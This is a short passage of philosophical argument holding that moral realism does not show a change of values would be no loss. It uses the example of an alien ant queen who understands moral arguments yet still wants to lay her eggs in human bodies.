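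Moral realism doesn't by itself support the claim that a change of values would be no loss. If there are objective moral truths, other values might be much better than human ones or much worse, and we can't infer which from the fact that human values evolved on the savannah. If there are no such truths, people can still judge the loss by what they care about, and most would consider a universe without conscious life a terrible loss. A realist could add that the ant queen is mistaken to think human suffering doesn't matter, but she might understand the argument perfectly and still want to lay her eggs in human bodies. A realist who hoped to live alongside her would therefore also have to care about what she wanted.
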